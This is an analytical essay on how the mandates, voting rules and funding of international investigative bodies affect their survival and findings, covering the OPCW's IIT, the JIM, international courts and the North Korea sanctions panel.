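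The Secretariat has continued to prepare. In May 2025 it sent 13 inspectors to Slovakia to practise with live chemical agents, and its mobile laboratory and outside laboratories are available for ad hoc missions as well as formal inspections. The unused clauses have therefore helped to maintain skills that the OPCW uses elsewhere. They may also deter cheating, although deterrence would leave no trace. But after 28 years without a request, a government hiding weapons could reasonably consider the risk of a challenge inspection small.

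The IAEA's experience suggests that the main problem is how investigations start. The agency's reporting rule is also part of a founding treaty, and it has produced six findings. Nuclear inspectors visit regularly and must report what they discover, so no government has to make the first accusation. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear material is easier to count than chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that an investigating power written into a treaty will be used if one state must first challenge another.

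### Deadlines that members could not extend

The CWC also shows what can happen when states entrench a requirement they later cannot meet. Article IV required members to destroy their chemical weapons within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, by 29 April 2007. The verification annex allowed extensions, but "in no case" beyond 15 years, or 29 April 2012.

In 2006 the Conference gave Russia and the United States the full extension. The United States had warned in its request that it did not expect to finish by the extended deadline. By the end of 2011, Russia had destroyed about 60 per cent of its 40,000 tons and the United States about 90 per cent of its 28,000 tons, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Libya was also late. Its destruction plant had broken down in February 2011, and civil war and UN sanctions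 then delayed the repairs.

Members considered changing the treaty, but a single objection could have defeated an amendment. The easier procedure for annexes could not have changed the ten-year limit, because the limit is in Article IV itself. Members also considered penalties under Article XII, but the Executive Council did not think this was workable. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* records that the Conference had never used that article before it suspended Syria's rights.

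In December 2011 the Conference let Libya, Russia and the United States continue destroying their weapons at their own expense, under plans with new target dates and continued OPCW supervision. It did not formally declare that anyone had broken the treaty. Russia planned to finish in December 2015, Libya in December 2016 and the United States in September 2023.

Iran objected that the Conference should have recognised the delays as non-compliance, reported them to the United Nations and set a strict time limit. Iran had a strong case on the treaty's wording, since the final date allowed no exceptions. But a formal finding would not have made the destruction plants work faster, and the three states were destroying their weapons under inspection. SIPRI reports that the OPCW finished destroying all declared stockpiles in 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final date.

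The legal basis for the decision was probably Article VIII(19), the general clause that supporters of the IIT also rely on. The Conference had used the same clause to dismiss José Bustani in 2002. An international labour tribunal later set the dismissal aside because the procedure was unfair, but it accepted that the Conference has "broad competence" over matters within the treaty's scope. Although the Conference could not move the 2012 deadline, it could decide how to treat the countries that missed it, so entrenched text gives less protection than the amendment rule suggests.

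The duty to destroy the weapons survived. Russia and the United States could not vote it away, and other members could keep asking for progress until the work was finished. The deadline caused trouble because it was set years in advance, when nobody could be sure how long it would take to burn or neutralise tens of thousands of tons of poison safely. A rule about who may request an inspection and how many votes can stop it does not depend on such a forecast.

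## Does the prospect of renewal change what investigators report?

A renewal vote lets states close an investigative body because of what it found, and it can also lead investigators to soften their findings so that states will keep the body open. Closure is public, and the voting record shows which states caused it. Softening is much harder to detect, because a softened report can look just like an honest report on a case with weak evidence.

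The end of the JIM is good evidence that closure happens. Russia said it objected to the JIM's methods, but it also vetoed a 30-day extension, which a government worried only about methods had little reason to fear.

### Pressure on the JIM in 2017

On 6 July 2017 Edmond Mulet, the head of the JIM, briefed the Security Council on the Khan Shaykhun investigation and then spoke to reporters. According to the transcript in Al-Bab's *Chemical weapons in Syria* (2017), Mulet said the panel received "direct and indirect messages all the time from many sides" about how to do its work. He said some senders made it clear they would reject the conclusions unless the panel worked as they wished. When a reporter asked whether the messages came from one country or several, Mulet said "from everywhere", and then put the number at more than one but fewer than 20.

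These governments were threatening to reject a report, not to close the JIM. But the JIM's mandate expired that November, so the difference was small if the government making the threat held a veto.

The JIM also faced pressure to blame Syria. Mulet complained that after every incident some governments automatically blamed the Syrian regime and others automatically blamed the opposition. Britain, France and the United States could veto a renewal too, and they might have withdrawn their support if a report had cleared Syria on thin grounds. The prospect of renewal can therefore push investigators towards an accusation as well as away from one.

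By October the JIM had a direct reason to go easy on Syria, because Russia wanted to read the panel's report before deciding whether to renew the mandate. The panel still blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack, though its evidence had enough gaps that it could have called the case inconclusive without writing anything false.

This is evidence against softening, but there are other explanations. The panel may have expected a Russian veto whatever it wrote, in which case an honest report would not have hurt its chances of renewal. Or it may have underestimated the risk to its mandate, because the Council had renewed it unanimously in November 2016, soon after the JIM had blamed Syria for three attacks. The panel may also have softened some details while keeping the main conclusion. For example, it named no officer or unit, though a panel under no pressure might also have lacked the evidence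 to name them.

To detect softening, researchers could compare early drafts with the published report, or findings issued just before a renewal vote with those issued just after. They could also give the same file to a second team that did not depend on renewal. The JIM made only six attributions, too few to compare findings before and after a vote, and the IIT could not serve as the second team because it is not allowed to reopen the JIM's cases.

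### When an honest investigator might hold back

Even honest investigators with no fear for their jobs can feel this pressure if they care only about how many perpetrators the public learns about. In July 2017 Mulet said the OPCW was working on six or seven other cases that might reach the JIM by the end of October. An investigator in that position could think that a cautious report now would let them solve several more cases later.

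This example uses invented numbers. A team has finished one case and has strong evidence against a state with powerful allies. If its mandate is renewed, it will solve four more cases and report them all honestly. A clear finding counts as 1, and a vague one that hints at the culprit without naming it counts as 0.6.

| What the team reports now | Value now | Chance of renewal | Expected value of later cases | Total |
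|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the state clearly | 1 | 30% | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Gives a vague finding | 0.6 | 70% | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Says the evidence is inconclusive | 0 | 80% | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 3.2 |

Naming the state gives the worst result, even for a team that wants only to expose perpetrators. In general, silence serves that aim better than a clear finding when the increase in the chance of renewal, multiplied by the number of later cases, is greater than 1. Here silence raises the chance by 50 percentage points, so it is the better choice if the team expects more than two later cases. With six later cases, an increase of about 17 points would be enough.

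Complete silence is no longer attractive if the next term will be no better than the present one. Suppose the team has one case a year and faces the same vote every year, with a 0.3 chance of renewal if it names the culprit and a 0.8 chance if it stays silent. If it always names the culprit, it can expect 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, clear findings before it closes. If it stays silent for the first year and names culprits after that, it can expect only 0.8 × 1.4, or about 1.1, because it has given up a finding for a chance to face the same choice again.

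But a team still benefits from being vague. If it gives a vague finding every year, it can expect a total of 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 2. On these numbers, the greatest danger of annual renewal is a long series of hedged reports, which outsiders would find hard to tell from ordinary scientific caution.

The example leaves out the damage to trust. If people discovered that a team had held back one finding, they would have reason to doubt all the others, including those that cleared a suspect. Many investigators would also refuse to make this calculation because they see reporting what the evidence shows as their duty. Investigators are therefore less likely to soften a finding, but the renewal vote still gives them the same incentive to do so.

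A different mandate term can change what investigators report. If the team's mandate covers all five cases whatever it reports, naming the state gives a total of 5 and staying silent gives 4. A fixed term that nobody can renew has the same effect, because the team closes on the same date either way. A long renewable term helps less, because it protects the early cases but the temptation to stay silent returns as the renewal vote approaches.

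An investigating body with a non-renewable mandate must stop when the mandate ends, even if it has unfinished cases. States can avoid this by giving the body a standing mandate and limiting each leader to a single term. No leader then needs governments' votes to stay in office, and the files pass to a successor. The OPCW has only the first half of this arrangement, because the Director-General, who is responsible for the IIT, can seek a second term.

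### Judges who could no longer be re-elected

No one has measured the effect of renewal on attribution investigators. The closest evidence concerns international judges, who also make findings against the governments that help decide their careers. In 2014, 17 of the 24 active international courts allowed judges to seek reappointment, according to a count cited in *Shaping the Bench* (Hermansen and Naurin, 2023).

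The European Court of Human Rights is especially useful to researchers. It hears complaints against the members of the Council of Europe, each of which has one judge on the court. That judge normally sits in cases against his or her own country and can publish a separate opinion, so the government can see how its judge voted.

Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) studied dissents at the European Court of Human Rights when judges served six-year terms and could be re-elected. It found no evidence that judges systematically followed cultural or geopolitical loyalties, but some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government. This pattern alone could not show that judges were changing their votes to keep their jobs, because governments might have chosen people who already agreed with them.

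A rule change made it possible to separate these explanations. Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights gave judges a non-renewable nine-year term. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* states that the purpose was to strengthen their independence and impartiality. The protocol opened for signature in 2004 and took effect in 2010, including for judges already on the court.

Stiansen, in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, used this change as a natural experiment. Sitting judges who lost the possibility of re-election became significantly less likely to side with their own state. Because governments had already chosen these judges, selection cannot easily explain the shift in their behaviour, so this is the best available evidence that the prospect of reappointment affects decisions.

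Protocol 14 also let single judges reject hopeless applications and committees of three decide repetitive cases, so the remaining cases may have differed from those before 2010. That makes evidence from the judges' reasoning a useful check. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, examined the arguments in separate opinions as well as the votes. Under non-renewable terms, judges wrote more opinions overall. More of these criticised the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. Judges were also more likely to describe violations as systemic problems and to advise their own states on how to fix them.

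This result is particularly relevant to investigators because it concerns how judges write as well as which side wins. Investigators can name the right culprit in a report and still treat the attack as an isolated event, or leave out the evidence that it was part of a policy.

*Gender and judging revisited* (2024) uses the same reform and reports that female judges favoured their appointing state more than male judges did, but only while re-election was possible. It proposes that this is because women face bias in selection throughout their careers and so depend more on the support of those who appoint them. If that is right, renewable terms put the most pressure on people with the fewest other routes to advancement, and a few such members could make a team vulnerable.

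Single terms do not completely remove a government's influence. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, warned that states might still have leverage over judges who would leave the court before retirement age. Some former judges had struggled to find suitable work. Investigators may be more exposed to this leverage than judges, because many are scientists, police officers or diplomats in mid-career whose next employer may be a government.

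### Secret votes and blocked reappointments

Some courts keep renewable terms but hide how each judge voted. The scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack describe the choice as a "judicial trilemma". Guim, in *The Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics*, summarises their claim that a court's designers can maximise only two of three values: independence, accountability and transparency. Accountability here means mainly that judges must seek reappointment, and transparency means that outsiders can identify each judge's position. If a court has both, governments can punish judges for their votes, which makes the judges less independent. Dunoff and Pollack based their account on interviews with current and former judges and on the design of four international courts.

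Judges at the Court of Justice of the European Union serve renewable six-year terms, but the court keeps secret how each judge voted. Hermansen and Naurin tested whether this secrecy protects judges. From 422 appointment decisions since 1952, they selected the 248 in which a judge's term had ended and the government could keep or replace the judge. Governments kept the judge in 73 per cent of these. The researchers then used party manifestos to measure how far the deciding government differed on economic policy from the one that had first appointed the judge.

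The greater the difference, the more likely the government was to replace the judge. A change between a conservative and a social democratic prime minister more than doubled the odds of replacement. The researchers found no such effect when judges resigned in the middle of a term, which suggests that the replacements were the governments' choice rather than the judges'. Governments also considered a judge's standing. In the Court of Justice proper, the higher of the two chambers whose judges governments appoint, they were more likely to keep judges who had handled important cases.

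This partly favors renewable terms, since governments seem to value influence and ability as well as political agreement. When votes are secret, a judge also gains little by changing a vote to please a government. But renewal can still change a court's decisions even if no judge softens an opinion, because governments can replace the judges. Similarly, a state that dislikes an investigation could agree to renew the mandate only if someone else leads it.

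It would not have helped the JIM if its three leaders had kept their individual views secret, because the Security Council voted on whether to renew the whole body and would still have known that it had blamed Syria. The independence of an investigating body that publishes a single conclusion therefore depends much more on how long its mandate lasts and who can end it than on secrecy.

A single government can block the reappointment of a member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. Members serve four-year terms, and reappointment needs consensus. *What's at Stake with the Appellate Body Reappointment Controversy* (2016) recounts that the United States blocked a second term for its own national, Jennifer Hillman, in 2011, and then moved against Seung Wha Chang of South Korea in 2016. These cases show that the threat of non-renewal is real,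 but not whether other members changed their rulings in response. The Strasbourg research helps to answer that question.

### How far judges resemble investigators

The Strasbourg studies measure whether judges favour the states that nominated them. The JIM's leaders were in a different position, since none came from Syria or Russia. The comparison with judges is closer for an investigator who needs the votes of the accused state or its allies to stay in office. It is weaker for junior staff, who may want to keep their jobs but do not decide what the report says.

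Unlike judges, who vote individually, investigators also write their report as a team. This could make it harder to soften the findings, because more people would have to agree and any of them could reveal it. But a vote on renewing the whole body threatens everyone's job and all the unfinished cases at once, so team members might persuade each other that caution serves the victims. We cannot tell from the judicial studies which effect is stronger.

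Pressure on a whole court is a closer parallel. From the mid-2000s several important member states criticised the Strasbourg court, threatened to leave or tried to change its powers. Stiansen notes in *Broadening the Margin of Appreciation?* that scholars have found the court became less likely in this period to rule against the established democracies on which it relies for support. That looks like a court softening its rulings to survive. But it is weaker evidence than the study of re-election, because no single reform lets researchers separate the effect of the threats from that of other changes, such as better protection of rights in national courts.

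The Strasbourg court continued to hear cases despite these threats, and its judges had long terms. The JIM's mandate lasted only a year at a time and its renewal could be vetoed, so its incentive to soften its findings was probably stronger. Yet its main finding went against the state whose ally held that veto. The judicial evidence gives good reason to expect some investigators to soften their findings under such pressure, but it does not show that the JIM's leaders did so.

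Protecting an investigative body's leaders from government influence can also make a government more likely to try to close the body. Guim uses Ecuador to argue that rulers who cannot hold individual judges to account may dismiss the whole court instead. States that give the leaders a single long term would therefore also need to make the body hard to abolish.

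## Can a permanent team work against hostile states? The OPCW team's record since 2019

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) has never had to ask governments to renew its mandate. Since it started work in June 2019, it has identified those responsible for seven chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian air force for six of them, and it investigated five of those six without access to the country. Opponents have not managed to close the team. In late 2026, unpaid dues from one of its strongest supporters threatened its work more than any hostile vote had.

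### How the team works

The IIT belongs to the OPCW's Secretariat and answers to the Director-General. According to Reuters' *Russia-Backed Move to Curb Powers of Chemical Weapons Watchdog Fails* (2018), ten specialists were to start early in 2019. The team began work that June with a coordinator, investigators, analysts, a legal adviser, an information systems expert and an administrative assistant (OPCW, 2019). Other Secretariat staff and outside experts supported them. The team and its supporting staff came from 13 countries, none of which was Syria or a permanent member of the Security Council.

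The Conference's decision of June 2018 limits the IIT to attacks in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) has confirmed and on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) "has not issued a report". The Secretariat interprets this slightly more broadly, to let the IIT also investigate attacks that the JIM examined without reaching a conclusion. It sent members a note with this interpretation for their information, without asking them to approve it.

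In 2019 the Secretariat counted at least 39 incidents in which the FFM had confirmed use or likely use. The JIM had attributed six, which left 33. The IIT chose nine of these to investigate first, based on the information already available, the number of casualties, the chance of finding more evidence and the type of chemical. Because the team picks cases it has some hope of solving, the fact that every report names a culprit is not a sign of bias, nor does it show how the team would do with the cases it passed over.

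The JIM graded its evidence at three levels, but the IIT uses only one, "reasonable grounds". The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) traces the phrase to the article of the Rome Statute under which International Criminal Court judges issue arrest warrants. A single standard is simple, but readers cannot easily tell whether the evidence for a finding far exceeded it or barely met it. In its latest report (OPCW, 2026), the team again leaves criminal responsibility to courts and final findings of non-compliance to governments.

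### Five reports

The last column of the table gives the time from the attack to the IIT's report, in complete years and months. For Ltamenah, the count starts from the first of the three attacks.

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Party the IIT held responsible | Time to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force | 3 years |
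| 12 April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 3 years 2 months |
| 27 January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 4 years 9 months |
| 22 February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State (ISIL) | 8 years 5 months |
| 21 January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 9 years 3 months |

The Ltamenah report addressed whether the sarin in several attacks had the same source, a question the JIM had left open when its mandate ended. The IIT compared the Ltamenah samples with those from Khan Shaykhun and with earlier samples, and concluded that the similarities strongly indicated a single production process. It knew of nobody outside the Syrian authorities who made sarin that way. The second sarin attack it attributed to a Syrian Su-22 came five days before the one on Khan Shaykhun, where the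 JIM had been unable to confirm the aircraft type. The IIT is not allowed to reopen that case, but its findings make the JIM's disputed conclusion more plausible.

The Kafr Zeita case shows how much work it can take to investigate a single chlorine attack. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and considered data on 13 samples. It measured the remains of a yellow gas cylinder that the OPCW had kept since April 2017. Chemists examined the corrosion inside the cylinder, a marker that forms in paint on contact with reactive chlorine, and the loss of zinc from the brass valve. The team used the chemical data to assess whether someone could have staged the scene.

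It concluded that a Mi-8/17 helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped at least one cylinder on a valley with a cave system, about 300 metres from a hospital. The gas injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more. The Tiger Forces, a Syrian military unit, controlled the helicopter. The team identified the unit's commander, but the Secretariat removed the name from the public version. At Ltamenah the team had been unable to establish the specific chain of command.

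### Why the findings took years

The JIM attributed the Khan Shaykhun attack in under seven months. The JIM and the IIT also each investigated one of two mustard attacks on Marea that took place 11 days apart in 2015. The JIM blamed ISIL for the first before the end of 2016. The IIT listed the second for investigation in June 2019 and blamed ISIL for it in February 2024.

Some of the delay came from the gap of about a year and a half between the two mandates. The rest came from waiting for the FFM to report and then for the IIT to start and finish its work, as the Kafr Zeita case shows. The FFM did not report on that attack until 31 January 2022, more than five years after it happened, and the IIT could not begin before then. The IIT opened its investigation 25 months later, in March 2024, just after publishing the Marea report, and took 22 months to investigate and write its report. The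 timing suggests that a team of this size can manage only one large case at a time.

A standing mandate let the IIT keep a case open for as long as it needed, whereas the JIM had less than four months for Khan Shaykhun. The drawback is that the IIT has no deadlines, and it has still not reported on three attacks from April 2014 that were on its original list. The mandate also did not speed up the FFM or enlarge the IIT.

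The OPCW has since counted 20 confirmed instances of use, evidently by grouping some of the incidents in its 2019 figure. Of these, the JIM and the IIT have together attributed 13, including all six that involved sarin or mustard, which leaves seven chlorine cases. The IIT has averaged one report every 16 months, so at one case per report it would finish in about 2035.

Such delays weaken any deterrent effect attribution might have. By the time the IIT reported on Kafr Zeita, Bashar al-Assad had been out of power for 13 months. All seven attacks the IIT has attributed took place before the Conference created the team, so its findings cannot show whether the prospect of an investigation would deter a government.

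Late findings are still useful to prosecutors. In a joint statement that March, the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons (2026), a group of 40 countries and the European Union, said that judicial proceedings over chemical weapons were under way in several of its members. It promised to cooperate with those proceedings as far as possible.

### The dispute over Douma

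The fiercest attack on the OPCW's credibility concerned its investigation in Douma, a town near Damascus where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018. In March 2019 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used there as a weapon. It had examined two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and one on a bed in a top-floor flat.

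In May 2019, a group of academics published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an engineer and OPCW inspector. Henderson thought both cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. If so, the rebels who held Douma might have staged the attack. In November, WikiLeaks published an email in which a second inspector complained that an edited draft of the FFM's interim report misrepresented the evidence. Russia and Syria cited both leaks as proof that the OPCW had suppressed inconvenient findings.

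The Director-General, Fernando Arias, first said that Henderson's assessment pointed towards attribution, which lay outside the FFM's mandate, and that he had therefore directed it to the IIT. In February 2020 he released the results of an inquiry into the leaks. Arias said that Henderson had not been a member of the FFM and had played only a supporting part in its work. The second inspector had left the OPCW in August 2018, before the FFM did most of its analysis. Arias said that neither man had seen all the evidence, and he stood by the FFM's conclusion.

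This reply addressed the two men's standing better than their arguments, since an engineer's analysis of a hole in a roof could be correct even if he did not belong to the team. The IIT gave a fuller answer in its January 2023 report on Douma, after examining the damage, the cylinders and whether the attack could have been staged. It concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people whom it could name.

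Strong evidence supports the IIT's answer, but the IIT works in the same Secretariat as the FFM and under the same Director-General, so the OPCW was in effect checking its own work. Using outside laboratories and experts reduces that problem, but a sceptic can reply that the OPCW chose them. A panel with no ties to the Secretariat could have settled the engineering dispute with more authority, and much sooner than 2023.

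The dispute also shows a drawback of dividing the work between two teams. Whether the cylinders fell from the air was the most important clue to who had used them, but the FFM's mandate excluded that question. The IIT started work only in June 2019, and its report on Douma followed more than three years later. In the meantime, the Syrian government and its allies could promote their own version of events. Corder's *US Says Syria Poses Threat to Global Chemical Weapons Ban* describes their wider effort to discredit investigators' conclusions about Syria's use of chemical weapons.

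### Votes that opponents lost

The Conference voted 82 to 24 to create the team in June 2018. That November, it rejected the Russian and Chinese proposal for a working group by 82 votes to 30.

States hostile to the team could also oppose the OPCW's budget. Reuters reported that members had usually adopted it by consensus and were being asked to vote on it for the first time. The table shows how opposition changed in later years.

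| Conference | Budget | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 2019 | 99 | 27 | Adopted by vote |
| 2021 | 2022–2023 | 102 | 12 | Adopted by vote, with 18 abstentions |
| November 2025 | 2026–2027 | – | – | Adopted by consensus, with Russia dissociating itself |

The 2021 figures come from *OPCW*, The Trench's account of that year's session, at which members also moved from annual to two-year budgets. A state that dissociates itself records its disagreement but lets the decision pass. The trend does not prove that support for attribution grew, because the budget pays for everything the OPCW does and a government can oppose it for other reasons. But opponents never came close to the third of the votes they needed to block a budget.

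The team's opponents were still resisting it in November 2025, when the United States (2025) complained at the Conference that the "loudest supporters" of Assad's dealings with the OPCW were now pressing the OPCW to abandon attribution. Their timing made some sense, since the government that the IIT had accused no longer existed. The American delegation answered that identifying perpetrators was essential to preventing further use of chemical weapons and to justice for Syrians.

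Russia also failed to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, which receives the IIT's reports. In a secret ballot for three Eastern European seats with terms starting in May 2026, members chose Slovakia, Slovenia and Ukraine over Russia and Armenia, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). Russia's seat on the Security Council, by contrast, is permanent. Iran, which had also fought the IIT's creation, won an Executive Council seat without a contest.

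### From a finding to a penalty

On 9 July 2020, three months after the IIT's first report, the Executive Council adopted its 90-day demands on Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. This was one vote more than the Council needed, so the decision would have failed if two of the 29 had abstained.

The Council also ordered inspections twice a year at the airbases the IIT had identified, with access to every building and to staff. The Director-General had to report on Syria's compliance within 100 days. The Conference suspended Syria's rights in April 2021, nine days after the IIT had published its second report, on Saraqib. The legal ground for suspension was Syria's failure to meet the Council's demands over Ltamenah, but supporters of the suspension could now also cite the new accusation.

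It took three years to attribute the Ltamenah attacks and just over another year to impose a penalty, so most of the time went on finding out who was responsible.

Assad's government remained in power for more than three and a half years after the suspension and never cooperated with an IIT investigation. Losing its vote in The Hague was a minor penalty for a government fighting a civil war, especially when cooperation might have exposed its commanders to prosecution. Syria also remained bound by all its duties under the treaty, and the Secretariat continued to report on them every month.

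### After Assad fell

The IIT opened the Kafr Zeita case in March 2024. After Assad fled the country that December, the new authorities gave the team what the OPCW calls "full and unfettered access" for the first time, along with documents about the attack. The team considered the former government's positions but found no concrete information to support them.

The standing mandate meant that a trained team with its own files was ready when Syria allowed access, though the mandate did not bring about that access. A one-year mandate dating from June 2018 would have needed six renewals to last until then.

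Later discoveries supported the suspicion behind the Council's 2020 demands. The Trench had pointed out that if Syrian forces used sarin in 2017, Syria must have either hidden part of its weapons programme or restarted it. In May 2026 the OPCW found 42 undeclared aerial bombs from the Assad era. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency, says that the OPCW verified their destruction in August. The OPCW had not verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November a team identified what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. The bombs confirm that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they do not prove who carried out any particular attack.

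Syria regained its vote while this work was still going on. The Conference had prepared for this in November 2025 with a decision that 44 states sponsored, including Syria, and from which only Brazil dissociated itself. On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council adopted Qatar's draft decision, which had 66 co-sponsors according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026) gives a political reason for ending the suspension, which had lasted more than five years.

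The 2021 terms required Syria to complete every measure first, but the OPCW did not verify the destruction of the 42 bombs until a month after the vote. By relaxing those terms, members rewarded a new government for cooperating and gave it a reason to continue, but they also gave up some leverage over the remaining work. The IIT's report on Kafr Zeita, then less than six months old, was not an obstacle because it blamed the armed forces of the government that Syria's new rulers had overthrown.

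### The money runs short

The IIT's costs have been part of the OPCW's regular budget since 2019. For 2026 the Conference approved total spending of €82.9 million, but the decision published by the OPCW (2025) gives no separate figure for the team. Under the decision, voluntary contributions would "primarily" fund mission activities in Syria for as long as that was sustainable.

To support them, the Conference created a Special Fund for the Syria Mission and put €438,498 into it, about 0.5% of the year's budget. The fund stays open until the Conference closes it, but only another Conference decision can add money to it.

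Donors can help with fairly small sums. In November 2026 Spain gave €300,000 for OPCW missions in Syria (Alsaidi 2026, *Spain allocates €300,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*). That is about two thirds of what the Conference had put into the fund. Voluntary funding lets supporters pay for work that others will not finance, but they can stop it without a vote or explanation. If the IIT relied on it, a government under investigation could claim that its rivals were paying the investigators.

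The greater danger in 2026 was unpaid dues, which members are legally obliged to pay. When the Conference opened on 23 November, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said the OPCW was in a "precarious situation". Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that a quarter of the annual budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid in full. RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026) puts the unpaid contributions at about €20 million. The United States' share of the regular budget has been about 22 per cent, which would make its bill for 2026 roughly €17.6 million.

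The OPCW has little money in reserve. Its Working Capital Fund, which covers temporary cash shortages, has a target of €8 million to €9 million, less than half the missing amount. Late payments may not help either, because they often arrive too late for the OPCW to spend in the year they were meant for.

Dallafior ordered every unit of the Secretariat, which includes the IIT, to suspend operational activities from 1 December while the organisation took stock and revised its plans for 2027. Deutsch adds that the OPCW might have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria.

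The United States had helped call the 2018 session that created the IIT, and it had defended attribution at the Conference a year before the crisis. Nothing suggests that it withheld the money to stop the team. But whatever the reason, the investigators have to stop work when a supporter doesn't pay, just as they would if opponents voted to stop them.

Dallafior also told the Conference that the aim was to normalise how the OPCW handles Syria. Routine inspections would replace most of the special arrangements once the remaining weapons are gone. The IIT is harder to fit into this plan because its unfinished cases concern past attacks and will remain after that. Its mandate continues unless the Conference votes to end it, but members could let the team shrink by giving it too little money to take on another case.

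## Does the legal form or the voting rule decide which investigators survive?

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) closed after two years, while the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) is in its eighth year. The JIM's mandate had an end date and was subject to a veto, and neither is true of the IIT's. Comparing only these two bodies therefore cannot show how much each difference matters.

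Some other international bodies have mandates that expire but need only a majority to renew them, and some have open-ended mandates under the Security Council, where the veto still applies. Not all of them attribute treaty breaches, but each makes findings that some governments would like to prevent. The panel on North Korea monitored sanctions, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) prepares files for prosecutors, and the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a court.

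| Body | Legal basis | End date | Who decides | Voting rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIM | Security Council resolution | Yes | Security Council | One permanent member can block renewal | Expired in 2017 |
| Expert panel on North Korea | Security Council resolution | Yes | Security Council | One permanent member can block renewal | Expired in 2024 |
| Inquiry on Syria | Human Rights Council resolution | Yes | Human Rights Council | A majority can renew | Renewed in 2026 |
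| Expert group on Yemen | Human Rights Council resolution | Yes | Human Rights Council | A majority can renew | Voted down in 2021 |
| Iraq weapons inspectors (UNSCOM) | Security Council resolution | No | Security Council | One permanent member can block closure | Lost access in 1998, replaced in 1999 |
| IIIM | General Assembly resolution | No | General Assembly | Closure needs a majority | Still working |
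| IIT | OPCW Conference decision | No | OPCW Conference | Closure needs two thirds | Still in existence, short of money |
| WTO Appellate Body | Treaty text | No | WTO members | Each appointment needs consensus | Unable to hear appeals from December 2019 |
| IAEA inspectors in Iran | Treaty text and safeguards agreement | No | IAEA members | Removing the power needs an amendment | Shut out of bombed sites since June 2025 |

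### North Korea: a veto after fifteen years

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear weapons in 2006. In 2009 it created a panel of experts to examine whether states were applying them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the panel had eight members appointed by the UN Secretary-General. They analysed information for the committee of Council members that oversees the sanctions and reported twice a year.

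The panel's mandate expired unless the Council extended it, and for most of the panel's existence the extension was a formality. The vote in March 2015 was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *During Busy 2015, Security Council Breaks New Ground in Fighting Terrorism*. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed another one-year extension. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained (Associated Press, 2024). The panel closed on 30 April.

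With the JIM, Russia had shielded an ally, but after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 it had its own interest in the vote, because the panel's experts were examining its conduct. Western governments accused it of buying North Korean weapons for the war, which would itself break the sanctions. In the *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (Japan's Mission to the UN, 2024), the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain called the veto an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea "and by Russia itself". Russia replied that the sanctions no longer reflected reality and that the panel served Western interests.

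Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) explains that members postponed the vote by six days to allow more negotiation, which produced no revised text. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to come up for renewal every year. It had good reason to ask, because the sanctions have no end date. Russia and China have argued for easing them, but that would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

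Russia could therefore get rid of the monitors by itself, but not the sanctions they were monitoring. The Council's voting rule was the same in both cases, and the outcomes differed because only the monitors' mandate had an end date.

Years of easy renewals should not reassure anyone that an investigative body will last. If the chance of a veto is 5 per cent at each annual vote, the chance of surviving 15 votes is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent, so the body is more likely than not to close within that time. The real risk is not constant, since it rises sharply when a permanent member has something to hide.

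Supporters of the panel then set up a replacement outside the UN, where no Council vote can close it. The United States and ten of its allies and partners founded this body, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in October 2024. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the team has published two reports, one on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia and one on North Korea's cyber operations and IT workers. The old panel would have published three or four in the same period.

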